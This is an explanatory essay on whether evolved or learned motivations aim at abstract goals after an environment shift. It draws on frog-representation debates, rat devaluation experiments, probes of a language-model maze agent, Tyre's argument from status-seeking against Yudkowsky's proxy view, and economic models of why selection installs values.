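# Do evolved or learned motivations pursue abstract goals when the environment changes?

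## What would show that a motivation aims at an abstract goal?

A motivation, or drive, is whatever makes some outcomes attractive to an animal or a trained system and so steers its behaviour. Natural selection formed the basic motivations of animals, including humans, and training forms something comparable in artificial neural networks. Both may later have to act in conditions quite unlike those that formed them, and researchers disagree about what their motivations then pursue. Some motivations seem to attach to a particular sight, taste or sound, while others seem to aim at an abstract goal, such as being respected. An abstract goal is one that is defined by a concept and can take very different concrete forms.

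The main example in this dispute is the human pursuit of social status (the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person). People seek status in professions, games and online forums that their distant ancestors never encountered, and the writer Eli Tyre has argued from this that evolution can aim a motivation at an abstract concept. His critics answer that simpler rewards plus learning would produce the same behaviour. The question matters for artificial intelligence because developers want a trained system to keep pursuing what they intended when its surroundings change, and human drives are a familiar example of motivations that persisted after such a change.

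### Selection, reward and wanting

Human ancestors who found enough ripe fruit and honey had more energy and, on the whole, left more descendants. In general terms, natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how far an organism spreads copies of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. But selection works over generations, so it cannot directly guide a hungry child's choice of food. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, concludes from this that the goals of behaviour must rest on patterns of reward. The brain therefore contains a reward function, a rule that determines which events reinforce behaviour, and a sweet taste is one such event.

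The child may end up wanting something that appears nowhere in her genes or her reward function, such as the chocolate cake in the kitchen. She learned about cake, and she knows where it is because she has a world model, the learned picture of the world that a brain or network uses to predict and plan. An AI system's motivations are also distinct from its reward function. A programmer sets the reward function, a training algorithm adjusts the network, and the finished system's motivations result from those adjustments.

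Sweetness is a proxy for energy, which means that it accompanied this target in the original environment but may not in a new one. It is also a sense-level cue, a proxy close to raw perception. Other proxies are further from perception, such as being liked by the neighbours, which might be a proxy for getting help in a famine. When manufacturers began to sell artificial sweeteners, they produced an environment shift, a change between the conditions in which a motivation was formed and those in which it now acts. A glass of diet lemonade is then a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the target and pursuing the proxy lead to different behaviour, because a creature that wanted energy would leave the glass alone and one that wanted sweetness would drink it.

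It seems common sense that a person may want sex without wanting babies or bonding, even though the babies and bonding may be what mattered for fitness. That is reason enough to distinguish what selection favoured, what the brain rewards and what the person wants. It is also a difficulty for the philosopher David Papineau's theory of desire, which comes close to reading what a creature wants directly from what selection favoured, without considering the reward function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* summarises his account, a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour the ability to form that desire. The desire for food is for food because getting food is how the desire helped. The theory also has difficulty with new desires, which have no history of selection, but Papineau can answer that concepts get their meaning from older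 desires and then combine into new ones.

### Four properties that are easy to run together

A commenter on Tyre's essay distinguished four things that "aiming at a goal" can mean. A motivation can work through a world model, so that a person feels drawn to something because of what she knows and not only what she senses. She can consciously pursue a goal by following planned steps for months or years. Her motives in some part of life can serve a single purpose across contexts. Her goal can also match a target that somebody specified without first looking at what people actually pursue.

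A motivation can easily have some of these features without the others. A child who hears the ice-cream van and runs for her purse relies on a world model, since the jingle is not sweet, but she plans only as far as buying the ice cream. A couple may plan for years around having children, after earlier years of using contraception and having sex for its own sake. They plan long-term, but their reproductive motives do not serve a single purpose. A miser whose work, friendships and holidays all serve to enlarge his hoard has a single purpose, but no theory of what selection favours identifies the hoard as the goal.

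Behavior can also match an independently specified target without any planning. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea describes how the bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles at random into a new direction. This often carries it out of danger. A chemist could specify the target, "away from the harmful chemical", without watching a bacterium.

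For status, the match with an independent target is the hardest of the four to establish. Evolutionary theory defines inclusive genetic fitness, so a biologist can say fairly clearly when somebody fails to pursue it. Status has no comparable definition, and the commenter doubted that anyone had specified it well enough even to check whether people aim at it. Somebody who schemes for ten years to win a prize gives good evidence of a world model and planning. But the scheming doesn't establish whether the prize, the applause and the corner office all serve one purpose, or whether that purpose is status as a theorist would define it.

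### What the frog snaps at

Watching a creature only in the environment that formed its motivation cannot show what the motivation aims at. A standard example in philosophy is a frog that darts out its tongue when a certain cell in its visual system fires. The cell fires when something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's view. In the pond, such things are mostly flies, and flies are food. The frog could be aiming at flies, at small dark moving things, or at food. All three hypotheses predict the same snaps at the same moments, so watching the frog in the pond for longer would not help decide between them.

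The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the frog's evolutionary history cannot decide whether its snap is aimed at flies or at small dark moving things. In a habitat where every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly, snapping at one helps the frog just as much as snapping at the other, so the history fits both descriptions equally well. The usual reply is that "selected for" is a causal notion. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping kept ancestors alive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping even though the two always came together. Shea uses the same reasoning to rule out "small dark thing", because being small and dark did not nourish frogs. He also rules out "something that promotes fitness", which restates that the snap helped without explaining how.

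This reply rules out features that merely accompanied the causes, but it leaves every link in the causal chain as a candidate. The frog got its food by detecting small dark moving things, so the detecting and the eating both helped the mechanism to spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how specialists disagree about what the frog's visual signal represents. Karen Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. Ruth Millikan looks at what the rest of the frog needs in order to use the signal successfully, and concludes that it represents frog food. Shea does not settle between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and he thinks a system this simple supports nothing more precise. Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* proposes setting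 intuition aside and asking which answer fits the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, a test that Millikan's answer fails.

Shea and Neander agree that a frog snaps at a dark pellet on a fine wire as readily as at a fly, but they disagree about what the frog's signal means, so Shea would count the snap at the pellet as a mistake and Neander would not. Neander's description is more useful for predicting what a motivation will pursue after the environment changes, since the frog would presumably keep snapping in a pond full of pellets. A similar disagreement can arise about status. If a man seeks the applause of strangers online, one observer can say that he has got what his motivation aims at and another that he hasn't, and they may differ only because they started with different descriptions of that aim.

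### What "robust" means

Writers often call a goal robust when it survives a change of environment. Shea defines robustness for outcomes. His opening example is a squirrel raiding a bird feeder. It crawls along a thin branch, fights the wind, loses its balance and recovers, and gets past the "squirrel-proof" collar to reach the nuts. In general, an output F is a robust outcome function of a system S if and only if S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and does so across a range of external conditions that affect success.

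The range of inputs depends on how many kinds of input there are, and the range of external conditions includes only relevant ones. A mechanism that switches on at 19.5, 20 and 20.5°C has responded to one kind of input. If a rise in light levels also switches it on, it has responded to two. For a plant that scatters seeds, the position of the nearest gap in the forest is a relevant condition because it determines where a seedling can grow, while the alignment of the planets usually isn't. A ball that only shakes will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost any starting point, but it doesn't meet the definition, because no input changes what it does.

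A system can be robust in Shea's sense without using varied means or representing its goal. A plant that throws its seeds in all directions can qualify, and so can a frog that always strikes with its tongue in the same way. Robustness in this sense is therefore fairly easy to achieve. It also comes in degrees, so saying that status-seeking is robust conveys little unless we specify over which inputs and in which conditions.

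It also matters how the robustness comes about. Shea describes two kinds of correction in reaching. When a person reaches for an object and experimenters secretly move it during an eye movement, the arm corrects its course in flight. When people wear goggles that shift the whole view by 15 degrees, they miss by nearly that much at first and hit the target again only after a series of attempts. Patients with damage to the cerebellum still correct in flight but do not adapt to the goggles. Something similar could hold for motivations. A drive that finds its target at once in new surroundings is better evidence of an abstract goal than a drive that misses it at first and recovers through new rewards. Most observations of people in modern settings come too late to tell the two apart, because they show only the behaviour after any recovery.

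### Four tests

An observer who can design situations can learn more about an agent's goal than one who only watches. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behavioural experiments can in principle identify the goal under strong assumptions. The agent must see its whole environment, pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to choose those environments. Arghal and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, the networks behind chatbots. The assumptions hardly fit people or rats either, so in practice experiments offer only partial tests.

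The most direct test is to separate a cue from the target and see which one the agent follows. Arghal and colleagues did this with a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that moved step by step through a maze drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the agent had to fetch a key first, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. Where two equally short paths led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. So the key itself attracted the agent, but only weakly compared with the goal.

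When a cue is separated from the target, a creature that follows the cue is motivated by it, provided that the creature noticed the separation. Someone who drinks diet lemonade believing it contains sugar might still be seeking energy. If the creature follows the target instead, this rules out only that cue, and the creature might be following another one that the experimenter forgot to separate. A creature that has a goal but lacks the ability to reach it can also look as if it has no goal, which is one reason Arghal and colleagues varied the difficulty of their mazes.

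A creature with an abstract goal should also pursue forms of the target that it has never met. For example, animals and people can learn to choose the more numerous of two collections, but a more numerous collection often has a larger total surface area too. If their choices follow number across many sorts of collection, number explains the choices better than area does, and Shea concludes from experiments of this kind that the system behind them represents number. Pursuing a new form is weaker evidence of an abstract goal if the new form shares an unnoticed cue with the old one, or if the creature has had time to learn in the new setting. Failing to pursue it is also ambiguous, because the creature may want the target but not recognise it.

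The surroundings can change while the target keeps the same form. Arghal and colleagues rotated, reflected and transposed their mazes, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. This is robustness across external conditions, in Shea's sense, but the goal was a marked square throughout.

Another test, outcome devaluation, comes from research on animal learning and was developed by Adams and Dickinson with rats. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable to the animal, for instance by letting it eat its fill, and returns it to the lever with no food on offer. An animal that presses out of habit keeps pressing, while one that presses to get the food presses less, even before new experience at the lever could have taught it to. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice earned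 one flavour of a nutritional drink, then had access to either that flavour or another for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

Such a drop meets the desire criterion for goal-directed action in Dickinson and Pérez's *Actions and Habits*. Their belief criterion also requires that the drop depend on the animal connecting the action with the outcome. A result with no drop is harder to interpret, because a strong habit and a weak grasp of the outcome would look the same.

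Small details of the set-up can reverse the result. Steven Byrnes compares two experiments in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. In one, Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty but not hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already encountered sugar-water while thirsty favoured the lever. In the other experiment, Robinson and Berridge used rats that had never lacked salt. A small stick came out of the wall, and eight seconds later a device squirted disgustingly salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid the stick. Then the experimenters injected chemicals that induce a feeling of severe salt deprivation, and almost at once the rats ran to the stick and gnawed it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive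 Salience* reports similarly that rats short of salt for the first time sought out sour or bitter drinks they had previously tasted mixed with salt, even though the drinks no longer contained any.

The salt-deprived rats look impressively flexible because they pursued something they had only ever learned to avoid. Byrnes suggests that the stick triggers a learned expectation of salt, which an innate circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem treats as good whenever the body is short of salt. If he is right, the flexible behaviour depends on a fixed link to something close to a taste. The thirsty rats may have failed because the lever was several steps away from the drink, too far for the expectation of drinking to reach the innate circuit. In support of this, rats that had learned to work for food while hungry kept pressing the lever when full, but seldom opened the flap covering the food.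 Byrnes also warns that it is hard to infer an algorithm from the behaviour it produces, and this caution applies to his own account.

Outcome devaluation can show that behaviour depends on what an outcome is currently worth to the animal, but that outcome may still be something concrete, such as a flavour. One could adapt the method to status by telling a member of an online forum that automated accounts had cast all the votes for her posts. If she lost interest in the votes, the vote count was not what she wanted. Researchers would need another experiment to tell whether she wanted respect or the pleasant belief that she had it.

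Researchers can also look inside artificial networks. Arghal and colleagues used probes, small models that learn to read information out of a network's internal activity. They recovered a coarse map of the maze showing the agent's position and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. After the agent had reasoned in words, the activity held less information about the wider layout and more about the next move. Finding information inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. To show that, researchers have to alter the representation and check that the behaviour changes. Li and others, cited by Arghal and colleagues, did this with a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal representation of the board affects the moves it predicts.

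Even when a representation demonstrably drives behaviour, we still have to work out what it represents, as with the frog. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the internal activity of language models that tracks whether the model is doing well. To find it, the researchers generated 300 conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a metaphor", and the user tells it only whether each attempt earned +1 or -1. At some point the model discovers the rule and gets every later paragraph right on the first try. A correct answer always earns a +1 from the user in these conversations, so their construction alone doesn't show whether the direction represents success at the task, the user's approval or the +1 itself. Testing this would require conversations in which these three don't always occur together.

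## What is the argument from status-seeking?

Tyre's argument about status is a reply to an older argument about sex and sugar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the older argument in two essays in 2007 and has used it ever since. He argued that natural selection could give humans only a collection of proxies for genetic fitness, and that these proxies failed when conditions changed.

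### Why no ancestor wanted genetic fitness

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) begins with the fact that nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness. The concept is subtle. People share about 95 per cent of their genes with chimpanzees, but fitness depends on the genetic variation within a species, and by that measure a person's relatedness to a sister is one half. Even someone who wanted to maximise her fitness would have done it badly without knowing the many causes of reproductive success, which biologists worked out only recently.

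Yudkowsky thinks a creature could, in principle, aim directly at fitness. If it valued reproduction and knew that starvation prevents it, it would eat without needing to feel hungry, and it would give up fatty food once it learned that fat had become harmful. But evolution had to build on existing brains, which for millions of years had learned from rewards and could not plan far ahead. An animal with such a brain can learn how to get another apple if the first one tasted good, but it cannot work out that eating sugar in autumn builds the fat it needs to survive the winter and mate in spring. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to pursue what they already found rewarding, because this required a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around fitness. Yudkowsky calls the result "godshatter", the single criterion of fitness broken into many separate desires.

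His companion essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), applies this to taste buds. They have not changed since sugar and fat were scarce, but a scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw even though its designer made it to turn screws.

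In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky applies the human case to machine learning. Evolution selected for one simple criterion but did not produce minds that pursue it, so he expects that training an AI system on a simple criterion need not produce a mind that pursues that criterion either. Again he does not call the problem insoluble in principle. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, updates the examples. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, these include that people often prefer ice cream to bear fat with honey and salt, although the bear fat has more calories, and that some deliberately consume the artificial sweetener sucralose. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small gap between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became a large one when people invented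 Oreos and Doritos.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects to the sucralose example. It argues that evolution wasn't "trying" to get people to eat calories, and that where overeating damages health and fertility, a calorie-free sweetener moves people closer to what selection favoured. That seems right about fitness, but a person who chooses sucralose is still pursuing sweetness, like the drinker of diet lemonade.

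Yudkowsky and Soares treat prestige as another failed proxy. *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, points out that people compete far harder for promotions and Ivy League places than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. It also imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to illness but leaving the child's personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually welcome it, and conclude that people want children rather than copies of their genes. The thought experiment separates these two desires well, but its result is only a guess for now.

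Status was already on Yudkowsky's list of proxies. *Thou Art Godshatter* mentions it alongside sex, as well as rewards for forming alliances and arguing persuasively, none of which is close to raw perception. The strict view, that evolution can instil only goals near the senses, goes further than the essay does, so an argument against the strict view could succeed without undermining most of Yudkowsky's explanation. Tyre says he has sometimes heard people claim or imply the strict view, and that he believed a story of this kind himself in about 2020.

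### Tyre's argument

Where Yudkowsky and Soares see a failed proxy, Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) sees a success of an unexpected kind. "Aligning" a creature here means getting it to pursue a particular goal, as developers try to do with AI systems. The argument has five steps:

1. What earns status varies enormously between cultures. It can be money, military success, technical skill or a scientist's h-index, a score based on how often others cite her papers.
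2. People nevertheless reliably learn what counts as high status where they live.
3. Their planning then makes use of what they have learned. Some people steer a career for decades, in a profession that no ancestor knew, in order to become prestigious.
4. Natural selection therefore gave many humans a motivation aimed at the concept of status, and that aim survived the shift to technological civilisation.
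5. The usual story, in which the invention of condoms proves that evolution failed to align humans, is therefore less convincing, and the human case is good news for AI.

Commenters asked why Tyre singled out status when love, curiosity, altruism, eating and breastfeeding have also survived the shift. He answered that curious people just do what interests them, without needing a concept of curiosity, and seldom plan their lives to maximise it, whereas "maximising status" describes some people's plans rather well. This distinction is reasonable, but Tyre was less careful with the other examples. He suggested that romantic love is mostly a strategy for getting other things, and that it is debatable whether most attempts to do as much good as possible are better described as status-seeking. If a theorist can reclassify altruism like this when it suits him, it is hard to say what evidence would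 count against the third step.

### What Tyre withdrew and what he kept

Tyre later called his essay badly written and said it deserved the pushback. In his restatement, he accepts that evolution did not align humans with genetic fitness. He no longer presents the human case as good news, and says the argument doesn't show whether aligning AI is easy. He still argues that, in at least some circumstances, evolution can make a specific abstract concept a creature's long-term target, and that the creature will use its own intelligence to discover how the concept applies in new surroundings.

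Tyre supports this by contrasting status with sexual attraction. Heterosexual men are attracted to features such as unwrinkled skin and long legs, which went along with health and fertility, and a man who learns that a beautiful woman is infertile finds her no less attractive. For status, Tyre could not write a comparable list of sights and sounds that people want regardless of actual prestige. He allows that the brain may use some such cues to build its concept of status, perhaps how long others look at a person. But people also work for prestige on internet forums where nobody sees a face, so they cannot want only those cues.

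The two halves of this contrast test different things. The man learns that a woman's beauty does not indicate fertility, as it did for our ancestors. The equivalent for status would be learning that prestige won't bring what it brought our ancestors, such as allies, food or mates. A professor who learns this about a prize may well want it just as much, which would make her desire for prestige like the man's attraction to beauty. So the contrast may show that status is a more abstract proxy than smooth skin, but it gives no reason to think that people care more about what status is a proxy for. The restated claim depends only on the point about abstractness.

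The forums are good evidence against a drive that responds only to faces and voices. They are weaker evidence against an explanation based on simpler rewards plus learning, because forum members have had years of face-to-face approval to help them learn what votes and friendly replies mean. Steven Byrnes's account of the drive relies on roughly this kind of learning. Forums also supply visible cues, such as vote counts. Tyre couldn't list the cues, but this is also weak evidence, because a learned list would be long and would differ from person to person.

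Byrnes also doubted that any single concept is involved. A boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of film stardom at dinner without anything in his mind connecting the two. Tyre replied that a bundle of narrow adaptations is the null hypothesis, but that people pursue prestige in such varied forms that he suspects an implicit concept connected to their planning. This variety is some evidence for Tyre's view, but it would also occur if one underlying reward made each of these futures attractive separately. The boy would then have several goals, and an observer would supply the concept that unites them.

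### Drawing the target around the arrow

Tyre raised the most damaging objection himself, in a footnote. Perhaps status-seeking only appears to have survived the change in environment because we apply the word "status" to whichever parts of the ancestral behaviour survived. If so, it would have appeared to survive no matter which parts those were.

A commenter on the essay suggested this could happen because people count the failures for genetic fitness but the successes for status. They leave out the many people who plan their lives around raising children, and the many who put great effort into levelling up video-game characters or associating themselves from a distance with Taylor Swift or LeBron James, with little real-world benefit. A vague concept of status makes the successes easier to find, especially if it includes both seeking status and associating with those who have it.

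Another commenter listed some possible misfires of the drive: arguing with people on internet forums, becoming very good at an obscure hobby, and playing the hero in a computer role-playing game. A later reviewer of the essay thought examples like these show only that the drive is for "human status" in a broad sense, not for high-class or real-world status.

This answer works for the forum and the hobby, because other enthusiasts respect those who excel. It doesn't work for someone who plays the hero in a game alone, because nobody respects or defers to him as a result. Either his drive has misfired or he is playing for some other reason, such as fun. If status were defined broadly enough to say he had gained it, very little could count as the drive missing its goal, and the claim that the drive survived would be nearly empty.

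The reviewer preferred a different objection. Human genes led people to behave in various ways, and people then formed the concept of human status to describe that behaviour. With other genes, they would have behaved somewhat differently and called that behaviour status. A more general concept covers rank in all animals, but the reviewer argued that humans do not aim at it. For example, the reviewer did not start seeking to be groomed after learning that grooming marks status in some primates. The reviewer concluded that the human concept of status and human genes evolved together, with neither coming first, and compared this with Anthropic's Claude models, where the idea of "Claude" and the networks trained to fit it have developed together.

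The grooming example is weaker evidence than it seems. Being groomed earns a human no respect from other humans, so even a person who wanted status in the most general sense, high standing in her own group by whatever standard it used, would ignore it. Watching someone join a group in which grooming did confer rank would be more informative.

Still, it is plausible that the concept and the genes evolved together. Once members of a band deferred to good hunters or healers, that deference became part of the environment to which later genes adapted, and any new preferences would in turn have changed whom people deferred to. If so, the drive fits the concept because each shaped the other, which requires neither coincidence nor some way for evolution to target the concept precisely.

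The argument from status-seeking need not be circular if researchers define status first. An anthropologist can record whom people in a village consult, imitate and defer to without knowing what they want. She can then check whether other villagers pursue the things that earned this treatment, and she might find that they don't.

### Explaining everything afterwards

A related complaint is that status can explain people's choices after they make them but can't predict them. One commenter asked whether a man will spend the evening with friends or work on a project. If he sees his friends, we can say that good friendships are a mark of status, and if he works, we can say that he wants a promotion.

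Another commenter replied that the hypothesis still has some content, because it predicts that the man will probably do one of the relatively few things that could raise his status, rather than one of the many that would leave it unchanged or lower it. This is correct, but a man who wanted only company, or only money, would also avoid most of the pointless and self-destructive ways to spend an evening. To support status-seeking in particular, we need a prediction that we would not also make if he wanted only company or only money. One example is that he would accept lower pay for a more respected job where he knew nobody.

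Tyre relies on the economist Robin Hanson for the claim that status motivates a huge portion of human activity, and Hanson's explanations are open to this complaint. Hanson's *Status Explains Lots* uses status to explain several features of schooling, including prestigious teachers, frequent public ranking of students, and several classes at a time so that no one teacher is the "boss". In his Twitter polls, respondents said by seven to two that their college teachers were more impressive than their job supervisor at the time, and by two to one that their high-school teachers were. The polls suggest that teachers have prestige, but they don't show that this is why pupils have several of them. Pupils could have several teachers simply because few people can teach both chemistry and French.

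One participant in the discussion would stop treating status as a single variable. In their view, "status" oversimplifies friendship, caring, trust and other things that usually occur together, which is why it predicts behaviour moderately well. This can be tested because the components sometimes occur separately. For example, colleagues may admire a surgeon without liking her. It matters for Tyre's claim whether people would choose to be in her position or in that of someone mediocre but well liked.

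### How large was the shift?

Tyre assumes that modern life is a severe test for a drive formed in small bands. A commenter suggested that the test may be less severe than it looks, because people built modern institutions around the drive. Schools, platoons and companies put people in groups where they can compare themselves with one another, and add titles and ceremonies. Culture changes faster than genes, so most of the adaptation has probably been cultural.

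This objection seems to me the most underrated of those in the discussion.

If soldiers pursue a medal that an army designed to appeal to them, that is weak evidence that their drive for status would still lead them to status in unfamiliar surroundings. Confectioners likewise design chocolate to appeal to an evolved taste for sugar, and its popularity doesn't show that the taste has kept its original aim. Better evidence would come from new settings that nobody had arranged to reward status-seekers, which rules out forums that give their members vote counts and ranks.

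Another commenter asked how Tyre could tell a drive that had carried over well from one that modern life had distorted, replaced or added to. Tyre answered that he was more or less judging by eye and hoped the discussion would help.

Hanson's *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* proposes that people judge their relative status partly by their absolute wealth, so many people in a rich society feel and act as if they ranked high. In most social mammals high rank protects against stress, and high-ranking primates are healthier and live longer. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people would live longer after the industrial revolution, and Hanson thinks that medicine, nutrition and clean water explain the actual fall in mortality poorly. The fall is only weak evidence for his hypothesis, because so much else changed in those centuries. If he is right that people treat wealth as a sign of rank, then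 part of the psychology of status has misfired in modern conditions, much as the taste for sugar has. But people might still want real standing and merely misjudge how much of it they have.

### Status as a means to power

The remaining objection is that people do pursue status in very varied forms, but don't need a special drive to do so. One commenter cited Jacob Cannell's suggestion that status is a proxy for "empowerment", meaning influence over the future. Respect brings help, information and money, which are useful for almost any purpose, so a capable planner would seek it in any society without wanting it for its own sake. Someone who replied agreed that this undercuts Tyre's claim, since evolution would then have shaped people to want various things and to find strategies for getting them, including seeking status.

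This would explain the decades-long careers and the variety of standards without any innate link to status. Byrnes disagrees, and believes that the genome builds something like a status drive into the brain, more strongly in some people than in others. The later reviewer also thinks that people seek status for its own sake, even at the cost of other goals and of their general power to get things done. Cases of this would be the right kind of evidence, but the reviewer gave no examples. If officials often knowingly chose a famous post with no influence over an influential post that nobody would hear about, the usefulness of status alone would not explain their choice.

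### The claim that needs evidence

The version of Tyre's claim that is still worth testing after these objections is that evolution gave many people a motivation to win social status by whatever standard their group applies, including standards that no ancestor encountered. They want status partly for its own sake and will plan for years to get it. The claim doesn't require the motivation to be strong in everyone, and one commenter described chasing status for half a lifetime and then losing interest. It also doesn't require people to maximise status, and the reviewer thought that they mostly seek enough of it rather than as much as possible.

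The argument from status-seeking requires researchers to define status before they look at what people pursue. It also requires evidence from cases where respect is separated from its usual signs and benefits. When respect, signs and benefits occur together, simpler rewards, combined with learning and a good sense of what is useful, would lead people to the same forums and careers.

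## Why would natural selection install any goal other than reproduction?

Yudkowsky argued that nobody wants genetic fitness largely because evolution had to build on brains that could not plan. Several economists have concluded that a desire for descendants alone would be the best design for an animal that can plan, but only if it understood the world far better than any real animal does. Their models also give some indication of which other goals selection should favour.

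### Why goals and not fixed responses

In a world that never changed, an animal could manage without goals, because selection would favour whichever animals responded correctly. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes a forager who divides her time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. If the chance of finding each food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed her whole routine. These chances change too quickly for that, but the forager can see where the berries are this year. She does best if she inherits only a way of valuing diets that matches how much each contributes to reproduction, and works out for herself where to go.

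Goals are also simpler to specify than responses. In an extension of an example from *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001), an animal meets 100 foods in pairs. It would need 4,950 separate rules to choose correctly from every pair, but with goals it needs only 100 values and the ability to compare two of them.

Robson (2001) formalized this argument in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* An individual repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds, like two slot machines that pay out food. Each amount of food corresponds to a rate of producing offspring, and the individual's inborn values for the amounts match those rates. She alternates between the gambles, keeps a running total of the difference in value, and commits to the better one when the total passes a threshold. If she can gamble many times, this simple rule does as well as possible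 in evolutionary terms whatever the odds, even though she has no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proved that any rule that does this well for all odds must choose as if it contained exactly these values. This result concerns choices, so it does not establish that the brain itself contains the values.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced such a problem or ever competed with creatures whose responses were all fixed. He adds that keeping a running total requires a good memory. A creature that remembered only its last result, and switched whenever that result disappointed it, might never stop switching. The model may therefore explain the advantage of memory and reasoning more than the advantage of having values.

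The objection about memory seems the weaker one. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown odds. The birds accepted lower returns at first to learn the odds, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. But Vromen is right that the historical evidence is missing, so the model shows only what selection would favour if animals with goals did compete with animals with fixed responses.

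### Why not value children alone?

The forager could in principle value only children and treat food as a means to them, but Robson argues that a forager has too few children to learn which choices produce more. In a minimal example from Robson and Robalino, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. Someone who tries each once, keeps the one that did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B, the worse option, a third of the time, whereas someone born preferring A never makes this mistake.

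More realistic numbers make the problem much worse. Suppose that sharing meat with neighbours raises the average number of surviving children from 2.0 to 2.2, and that the number varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an observer would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.2² ≈ 880

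observations of people who share and as many of people who don't. Each observation is a whole reproductive life. Nobody could collect them alone, and a band of a few hundred people could not do so within a generation.

Selection can act on the difference without anybody noticing it. Suppose some people are born with a liking for sharing, and assume for simplicity that offspring always inherit it from a single parent. The ratio of people with the liking to people without it then grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. The liking would spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 96 generations, or roughly 2,400 years. A single new mutation would still usually die out by chance while it was rare, and sharing would have to remain beneficial for most of that time.

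An animal can learn about food much more easily than about children. If one hunting ground yields one standard deviation more meat per day than another, the same formula gives about 16 days at each to detect the difference. An animal that values meat can learn where to hunt within a season, and its inherited liking for meat replaces the evidence from 1,760 lives that it could not observe.

### Values that correct mistakes

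Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask which outcomes an animal should value for their own sake. In their model, an animal makes one decision, such as whether to take a meal that a rival is guarding. The true probability that it survives long enough to reproduce is p if it accepts the option and q if it rejects it. The animal has only noisy signals of p and q. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that genes cannot supply a correct rule for interpreting signals in every kind of situation, so the animal must use the same rule to estimate both probabilities.

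Success is worth 1 to the animal and failure 0, while the act of accepting carries an additional inborn value, y. Let Δ = p − q be the true advantage of accepting and δ the animal's estimate of it. The animal accepts when y + δ > 0. On the assumption that Δ does not fall, on average, as δ rises, the best value of y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

So whenever the animal is exactly undecided about a meal, accepting and rejecting it should be equally good for reproduction on average. If the animal's estimates are already right at that point, y should be zero, and making the meal attractive in itself would not improve reproductive success. An animal that interpreted all its information correctly would do best to value reproductive success alone.

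In one of their examples, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. For instance, it might know exactly how dangerous the meal is but have no idea how dangerous it is to go hungry. Without a taste for eating, the animal succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best taste, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent for an animal that also knew q. The taste therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost by not knowing q.

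An inborn value corrects the mistakes an animal would otherwise make in close decisions, so it need not reflect how important an outcome is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that selection need not make an animal value courtship if the animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

They use similar reasoning to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. If one in a thousand crossings of a snake-infested swamp is fatal and the rest are uneventful, somebody who tries to cross a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance of dying without ever having received a warning. If a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand people who eat it and makes the rest ill, somebody who tries it will almost certainly fall ill, survive and stop eating it. Inborn fear is therefore more useful against dangers that are likely to kill people before they can learn from experience.

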